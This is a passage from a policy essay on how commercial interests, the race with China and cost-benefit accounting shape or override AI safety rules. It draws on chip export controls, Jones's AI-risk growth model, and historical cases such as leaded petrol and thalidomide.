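International AI summits shifted their emphasis away from safety in the same period. Britain's 2023 summit produced a declaration on the risks of frontier models, which China signed. At the next one, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans. The Paris summit of 2025 was mainly about investment. Dozens of countries signed its statement on "open" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*. India called its February 2026 summit the "AI Impact Summit" and focused on spreading AI's benefits to more countries.

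The G7 group of rich democracies made a similar change. Its 2023 code of conduct asked developers to test their models for biological threats, among other things. Its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", as Kraus points out. He attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, whose tariff threats made other governments reluctant to disagree with it. But France had begun planning its summit and questioning Europe's rules before Trump's election. Kraus also lists industry lobbying, rivalry with China and the growing profits from AI as causes, but he does not try to measure how much each cause mattered.

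No summit had adopted a binding rule, so the change of emphasis did not override one. But it may have made binding rules harder to agree on, because a government that wants its neighbours to be strict too needs somewhere to negotiate with them.

### Selling AI chips to China

Rivalry with China is usually an argument against restricting American AI companies, but it is the reason for American limits on chip exports. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies, mainly to keep the chips from China's military. The reason for relaxing these limits is commercial. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China.

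In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would also need a licence for the H20, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia said this would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed its decision. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the reversal was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. He also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

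The lifting of the H20 chip restriction is one of the clearest cases of commercial interests overriding an AI safety measure, if a security control counts as one. Officials had identified the risk and imposed the restriction, then lifted it three months later. A cabinet member cited trade as the reason but also made a strategic argument, so commerce was not the only motive.

The December 2025 decision to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration defended the decision by saying that the chips were generations behind the latest technology (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). Many Republicans were unconvinced. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 to tighten control of such exports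 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026), but Congress had not passed a law by the end of November.

Licensing records are normally secret, but the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published some on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told reporters that the approvals raised doubts about "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000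 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how officials weighed the risk than of how much computing power China gained.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, had told cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 16 November BIS issued a rule to close this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote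 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips as a result.

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The Commerce Department both promotes and licenses American exports, so other departments may have had to insist that it issue the rule.

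A scandal probably helped too. Four days before the rule, Huang had resigned after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company already facing allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that US officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. They also report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang under pressure from President Trump. Restrictions that had been stuck for months came within weeks once the subject was in the news, which fits Culpepper's view that business loses influence as public attention grows.

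### The argument from the race with China

Supporters of strict export controls and opponents of domestic safety rules both say that America must win the AI race. Mast said so when he introduced his export control bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. Opponents of California's first AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. President Trump gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the May 2026 order on pre-release review. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

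As an argument against safety rules, it has five steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting military and economic advantage.
2. Safety rules slow a country's developers down.
3. China will not slow down if America does.
4. So strict American rules would hand the lead to China.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

If every step of the argument holds, a government that rejects a safety rule may be protecting its people from a greater danger, and the rejection is an override only to the extent that its reasons were commercial. Those reasons are hard to separate in practice, because many of the people who make the argument would profit from lighter rules. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells services to AI developers and the military, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling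 the president that America must win the AI war, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His financial interest does not make the argument wrong, so each step needs checking.

Abiri disputes the first step. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on one set of tests fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so he thinks any lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear. More recently, the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven. A small gap makes the lead hard to keep, but it also means a short delay could lose it. The lead may also matter more than it used to if AI systems can speed up AI research, because a country a few months ahead could then pull further away. Abiri's objection is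 strongest if progress stays steady and Chinese developers can keep copying American advances.

The second step concerns how much safety rules would slow American developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the effect of safety rules on the race as "so small that even the sign is uncertain". A rough calculation with the June 2026 order supports this for the mildest rules. If every American developer had to give the government 30 days with a model before release, the public would get each model 30 days later. The delays would not add up, because developers could work on the next model while officials tested the last. Thirty days is about a sixth of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates, and the 90 days in the May draft would be nearly half.

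Delaying releases might even set China back more than America. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would hurt America more than delays would, but ChinaTalk expects them to reduce its lead without eliminating it. These estimates depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

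Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often help innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But both companies also received large subsidies, so they are weak evidence that rules alone help innovation. Critics can fairly focus on stricter measures, such as a power to block a model, because a rule strong enough to stop a dangerous release must sometimes cost a developer a great deal.

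### Would China slow down?

China began regulating AI before the United States did, which contradicts the third step's assumption that China would never hold back its own companies. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for AI-generated images and voices in 2023, and it now requires companies to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. The rules mainly control the systems' output, but companies must also test the systems for security. China weakened its 2023 rules on generative AI before adopting them, so its officials, like Western ones, seem to balance control against growth.

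China has done much less about the most serious dangers. President Xi Jinping has called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". But according to the online essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy when the essay appeared, and DeepSeek had released one of its models for anyone to download without documenting any safety testing. This supports the fear that China would not match strict American rules on catastrophic risk, at least without an agreement.

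Sources disagree about whether China is racing to build the most powerful AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that it "does not yet appear bent on" doing so, and warn that an American sprint could provoke it into racing. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the claim that China would not slow down "complete BS". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that China's present priorities are a poor guide to its future ones, because its government has a record of moving huge amounts of capital quickly once it decides that a technology matters, as it did with solar panels and electric cars. American rules that would be safe while China is uninterested might therefore become risky within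 a few years.

### What if both sides lose?

The fifth step compares two harms. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, did this openly when he ordered the military to adopt AI faster, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not pursue the goals people give them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes him while criticizing the idea of a race.

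Rendall and colleagues think he has it backwards. They list three dangers in a race. America might lose it, fear of losing might lead to a war, as in earlier arms races, and people on both sides could lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. In that last case, it would hardly matter who built the systems first. This is the version of the game in which much of the harm falls abroad. Each country gains from moving faster and neither counts the full danger, so both end up worse off than if they had been careful. Anyone who thinks such a loss of control very unlikely will reject this comparison, and much of the dispute about racing is about that probability.

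Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down enough for safety measures to keep up while democratic countries keep their lead over China, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). His plan ends with worldwide coordination. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) objects that this would require cooperation from China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips.

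The two aims conflict, but rivals have managed such conflicts before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, while each was still trying to keep its technology from the other. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about how to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both governments would gain from that even if each still wanted to win. An agreement to slow the most advanced research would be much harder, because each side would have to check what the other was doing inside its data centres.

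## How costs and risks are counted before a rule is made

Companies and foreign governments often oppose a safety rule by pointing to its cost, and American agencies must weigh that cost in a cost-benefit analysis of every major rule. If costs are easier to count than the harm a rule would prevent, economic interests can prevail at this stage without any official intending it.

### How a cost-benefit analysis works

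Suppose an agency wants 200 factories to install filters that would prevent cancer among their neighbours. Its economists first estimate what would happen without the rule, since some factories might install filters anyway. Then they add up the costs of the proposed rule and of weaker and stricter versions. At $2 million a filter, the proposed rule costs $400 million.

Next they estimate how many deaths the filters would prevent, say 60. To compare deaths with dollars, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. American agencies use figures of about that size. At $10 million each, preventing 60 deaths is worth $600 million, which is $200 million more than the rule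 would cost, so the rule passes.

But cancer takes years to develop, and economists *discount* future benefits, counting them as worth less than immediate ones. If the 60 people would have died 20 years from now, a discount rate of 2% a year reduces the benefit to $404 million, and the rule barely passes. At 3% the benefit is $332 million and the rule fails. At 7% it is $155 million. For most of the period since 2003, the White House's guidance to agencies has been to use both 3% and 7%. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a rule against a slow-acting poison passes, even though the rule would prevent the same number of deaths at any rate.

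Delay also makes harm harder to measure. A supplier can quote the price of a filter, but linking a death to pollution takes decades of records. Joel Schwartz, who analysed the effects of lead for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explained in a radio programme by Annenberg Learner (2019) that measuring the effect of twenty years of exposure requires following people for twenty years, which is difficult because people move house. Harms that nobody can put a price on are usually left out of the total and described in the accompanying text, where they are easy to overlook.

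Cost estimates also depend on who supplies the numbers. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a study of EPA's water pollution rules in the 1970s. The affected industries sent most of the comments and nearly all of those about specific costs and limits. Between the first draft and the final rules, the agency loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates.

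Agencies also rarely count some costs, such as managers' time, interrupted production and investments that firms decide not to make. Models of the whole American economy suggest that such indirect effects make the long-run cost of regulation 30% to 50% higher than what firms spend on compliance. So the method does not always favour industry, although it puts delayed and uncertain harms at a disadvantage.

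### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the *burden of proof*, the duty to prove one's case or lose. Suppose 10 of 100 chemicals are harmful, and studies correctly identify 4 of the harmful ones and 36 of the safe ones but give no answer for the other 60. If the government must prove harm, the 6 remaining harmful chemicals can still be sold. If manufacturers must prove safety, those 6 can't be sold, but neither can 54 safe ones.

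American law puts the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on regulators in others. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but OSHA must show that a workplace hazard is serious before restricting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that exposure at the old limit posed a "significant risk", though the court did not find that the old limit was safe.

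For AI, the burden of proof is mostly on governments. A developer in the United States can generally release a model without proving that it is safe, and even the shutdown power that Newsom's report proposes for California would require compelling evidence. A licensing system would shift the burden to developers, which is one reason they resist licensing more than disclosure.

### Lead in petrol

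In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after handling the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General, the government's senior doctor, called a conference in Washington in May 1925.

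Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned there that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the additive's makers, replied that they would give it up if anyone showed it was dangerous, but not because of opinions. This put the burden of proof on the critics. A government committee then examined about 250 men, mainly drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might do harm and recommended further government study.

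The government did not follow this advice, and for about forty years most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the lead and car industries funded. Kehoe argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and was harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, the people Kehoe had considered normal were already contaminated.

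In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, and manufacturers of lead additives sued. A federal appeals court decided in 1976, by five votes to four, that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that lead from petrol had already made people ill.

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, and the following February EPA proposed relaxing or abolishing them. Its head, Anne Gorsuch, had reportedly told a small refiner that she would not enforce limits that were about to change. That would have been an override. But a national health survey showed that the average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, and in October 1982 the agency tightened the limits instead. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* notes that many refiners who had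 opposed regulation for decades now opposed the White House's attempt to relax it. Large refiners had already invested in making unleaded petrol, and weaker limits would have helped their smaller competitors.

EPA's economists and scientists then analyzed an even stricter limit. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated that it would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, but the link between lead and blood pressure was new and uncertain enough that EPA asked the public for more evidence. Without it, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. Almost half of that came from cheaper car maintenance. Children's health contributed only about $600 million because the analysts counted medical treatment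 and remedial teaching, which have prices, but not the loss of intelligence itself.

In March 1985 the agency cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon (GAO, *Air Pollution*, 1986). Schwartz (1994) wrote that the estimate of benefits had "neutralized the cost issue", leaving only timing to argue about. He was describing his own work, but the agency did adopt the rule despite the industry's opposition. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group, counts three industry attempts to reverse the lead reductions, in 1978, 1982 and 1985. Young children's average blood lead fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 4 around 1990, partly because food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans.

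Cost-benefit analysis worked for safety in 1985, and not only for lead. When EPA reviewed 15 of its analyses, it found that they had supported stricter rules as often as looser ones. But the 1985 lead analysis depended on data that the earlier rule had produced. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, notes that the agency made the 1970s cuts as a precaution, before it could put precise numbers on the harm. The survey then measured the improvement. Three critics of cost-benefit analysis, Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey, concluded that the method would have given the wrong answer if officials had relied on it in the 1970s. Carlin, an EPA economist writing in a personal capacity, questioned how sound their evidence was in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). Nobody can test what an analysis in 1973 would have concluded, but the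 analyst would have had far less evidence of benefits.

### Do forecasts exaggerate the cost?

Opponents of a rule stress its expected cost, so it matters whether cost forecasts are accurate. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. It used only regulators' forecasts, because an industry has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The draft counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the predicted figure. The published study found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

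Much of the error came from misjudging how much the rules would achieve. If an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each and only 50 comply, the rule costs $10 million instead of the forecast $20 million, but it also prevents only half of the expected pollution. Something like this happened with OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard, where spending was low mainly because many firms had not complied. When Harrington and colleagues compared the cost of each unit of pollution avoided, they found that EPA and OSHA had overestimated it about as often as they had underestimated it.

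Cost forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as permits that firms could trade. Some industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from American power stations were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Firms had found cheaper methods that the forecasters had not considered, as they also did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some of those savings may have depended on delay, which gave firms time to look for alternatives while officials were still arguing about the rule.

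The 28 rules are not a random sample, because they include only rules that somebody had studied afterwards, and economists are especially interested in tradable permits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 newer studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. Few of the studies measured total cost, so they cannot show whether forecasts are usually too high or too low. Fraas and colleagues also note that industry will quickly point out a forecast that is too low but has little reason to correct one that is too high. A cautious official should therefore expect a firm's estimate to be too high, but should not assume that the rule will be cheap.

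### Counting a catastrophe

Estimates for lead and sulphur dioxide could draw on years of measurements, but there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Economists instead multiply its probability by the harm it would do to get its *expected value*. Suppose a rule requiring tests of AI models before release would reduce the chance of a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans by 1 in 100,000. The rule would save 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion at $10 million each. If it cost $1 billion, its benefits would far exceed its cost, and it would still break even if it reduced the chance by only 1 in 3.4 million.

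The probability in this calculation is a guess, since no experiment can show whether the rule reduces the danger by 1 in 100,000 or not at all. Opponents can make similar guesses about AI's benefits. If AI were about to make medical discoveries that would save 100,000 American lives a year, a rule that delayed them by a month would lead to more than 8,000 deaths, a loss valued at over $80 billion. Either calculation can justify almost any policy if its author is free to choose the starting assumption. An official who ignores the catastrophe because nobody can measure its probability is in effect setting that probability at zero.

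### How much risk is growth worth?

In his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should use AI if it could make their consumption grow by *g* = 10% a year, but each year of use brought a probability *δ* of killing everyone.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes, and calls this ratio *v*. Another year of AI adds *g* to everyone's consumption and costs *δ* × *v* in expected loss of life, so people should continue as long as

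*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*.

At an annual risk of 1%, the loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use AI. At a risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, so they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the model.

People should not continue forever even at 1%, because *v* rises as they get richer. Once they have most of what they want, another year of life matters more to them relative to another dollar. They should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when *γ* is 2, and an eighth when *γ* is 3.

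When *γ* is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%. When *γ* is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

Jones then turns to a single gamble. AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability *δ*, or makes life better from then on. If *U*₀ is the value of the future without AI and *U*₁ its value with successful AI, people should accept the gamble if (1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. He calculates it for several versions of success:

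| | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10%, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth, and death rates halve | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because satisfaction then has a ceiling and the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Unlimited wealth would close the remaining seventh. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would be worth half of that gain anyway, once future benefits are discounted, so AI adds only a fourteenth of the ceiling, or 7.1%.

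The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. In the model, if AI halved the death rate, people would live about 200 years instead of 100, which would justify a much larger risk. The dispute about whether growth should take priority is therefore largely about medicine. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For someone with a *γ* of 2 or 3, that risk is mostly too high to accept for greater wealth but acceptable for doubling the human lifespan.

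The model has several limits, some of which Jones acknowledges. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people disagree because extinction would also end humanity's future. It includes only two options, using AI or giving it up, although waiting might make AI safer. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause, which is the best choice in some cases after a 2025 correction to its code. The model also assumes that one planner decides for everyone, whereas a real developer keeps much of the profit and bears only a tiny part of the risk.

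In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of about 0.3%.

How much a country should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Because these assumptions are guesses, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but in a third of them it was zero, because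 the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. He placed no value on future generations in these calculations.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while the federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million. Private developers also spend money on safety, so these two figures alone do not measure the gap. Jones also does not identify any project on which $300 billion could usefully be spent. But Jones shows that the value agencies ordinarily place on a life supports large precautions against a risk of even 1%, if those precautions work.

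### The case for growth

Supporters of growth can point to past rules that cost too much. Freeman's *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I* reviewed the main American environmental laws of the 1970s and found that removing lead from petrol and reducing soot and dust in the air passed the cost-benefit test, but controls on water pollution, car exhaust and many toxic chemicals failed it. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared about 500 ways of saving lives in the United States and found that the typical medical treatment cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the typical control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million. By that measure, a government would protect more people by dropping a weak rule and spending the savings on health care.

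Small differences in growth also add up. An economy that grows by 2% a year for fifty years ends up about 28% larger than one that grows by 1.5%, and richer countries can afford safer roads, cleaner water and better hospitals. This counts against a rule only if the rule keeps slowing growth, which a one-time increase in one industry's costs does not do.

The most ambitious version of this accounting covers human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress probably makes humanity safer in the long run. The *hazard rate*, the chance of an existential catastrophe at each moment, depends on the technology people have. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 1% a year. The chance of surviving is about 82% if the stage lasts 20 years, and about 90% if progress is twice as fast and the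 stage lasts 10. Stopping progress halfway through would be the worst choice, because the danger would continue indefinitely.

Their second argument is that richer societies buy more safety. As consumption rises, giving up a little of it hurts less, and people have more to lose if they die. In the model, a government therefore tolerates risky technology while the country is poor and restricts it increasingly as the country grows richer. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done. People who expect a richer future are also more careful now. A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

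The argument for speed depends on the danger eventually fading. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers on the subject have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. Their wealth effect is meant to explain why the danger would fade, but Aschenbrenner conceded in the first version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds to the danger fast enough and safety research yields too little. Speed also helps less if each new invention carries a separate risk, because inventing things faster does not make each one safer.

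The result also depends on all technologies speeding up together, including the ones that protect people, and this condition matters more for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while risky technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Exempting AI developers from a safety rule looks more like that example than like general economic growth.

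The wealth effect also depends on the government acting on its citizens' growing wish for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse their conclusion. If officials override safety rules under commercial pressure, a richer country may want more protection without getting it. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to halt economic growth, but a much weaker reason to drop a particular AI rule.

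### What AI safety rules cost developers

Official estimates of compliance costs are mostly modest. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. A firm without a quality-management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly on their safety tests. It estimated that the paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal before the department adopted the proposal.

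Industry's figures are much higher. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, calculated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It warned that a small firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, roughly the sum of the Commission's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and a year of maintenance. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the official estimates, replied that many firms already had quality management systems and that most AI would not count as high-risk.

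Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied a related law, Europe's 2018 privacy regulation. They found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. An estimate of paperwork does not include lost products like these. But the privacy law covered tiny developers, while the heaviest duties in the American state laws on frontier models apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

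For companies of that size, the cost of disclosure is small. If a law made a developer hire 50 more safety staff at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.1% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Delaying a release would cost the larger company more. If it expected a new model to raise its sales by 10%, a 30-day delay would postpone about $164 million of revenue, eight times the cost of the staff. The company would also lose customers permanently if a competitor did not have to wait.

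## Rules that follow disasters, and how they erode

Legislators give less weight to cost estimates in the months after a disaster. Those who have blocked a safety rule for years may pass it in weeks, because voters are watching. Once voters lose interest, companies covered by the rule start asking for exceptions, and they often get them.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the start of this cycle by comparing how Congress responded to oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Congress had failed for about fifteen years to agree on who should pay for oil spills, but it passed a law in August 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska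 in March 1989. Disasters do most to advance rules that somebody has already drafted. Earthquakes prompted more serious discussion of policy than hurricanes did because seismologists and engineers had organized and prepared proposals, while hurricanes had no comparable group of experts.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, described the rest of the cycle in "The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank" (2012), an article about the banking law passed after the 2008 crash. He argued that financial oversight follows a "regulatory sine curve", tightening after a crash and loosening as markets recover. Ordinary investors are a large, scattered group of the kind Olson described, and a crash gives ambitious politicians a reason to speak for them. Later the politicians take up other causes, but the banks still have their lobbyists. Congress also leaves most of the details to agencies, which take years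 to write them, so much of the rule-writing happens after the public has stopped paying attention.

Some loosening may be justified. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in "Regulating in the Dark" (2012) that legislators in a crisis know too little about its causes and adopt whatever proposals are available. She wanted such laws to expire unless Congress renewed them. Coffee objected that industry could easily block renewal and that reformers might not get another chance. The override test helps here too, because it separates rules that officials relaxed after finding them unnecessary from rules they relaxed only because of the expense.

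### Medicines after thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, few of them American. When Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the drug in the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of its safety inadequate. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey objected repeatedly while Merrell complained to her superiors. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked the drug to the birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

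Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. His bill limited drug patents to lower prices and required companies to prove that their medicines worked. In June 1962 administration officials and other senators' aides met industry representatives without telling him and cut much of the bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Senators then strengthened the bill again, but without the patent limits, and both chambers passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, twelve weeks after the article.

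Romano's complaint fits this law quite well. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The change that came closest to addressing Kelsey's problem was that the FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, whereas before, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

That change probably explains why the law has lasted more than sixty years. If the FDA does nothing, a new drug stays off the market, so a company that wants a weaker rule has to persuade somebody to act. Big drug companies also came to accept expensive trials that smaller rivals could not afford. The law may have done the public considerable harm. Sam Peltzman, whose model of regulators and voters appeared earlier, estimated in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans. Critics replied that new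 drugs had become rarer in other countries too.

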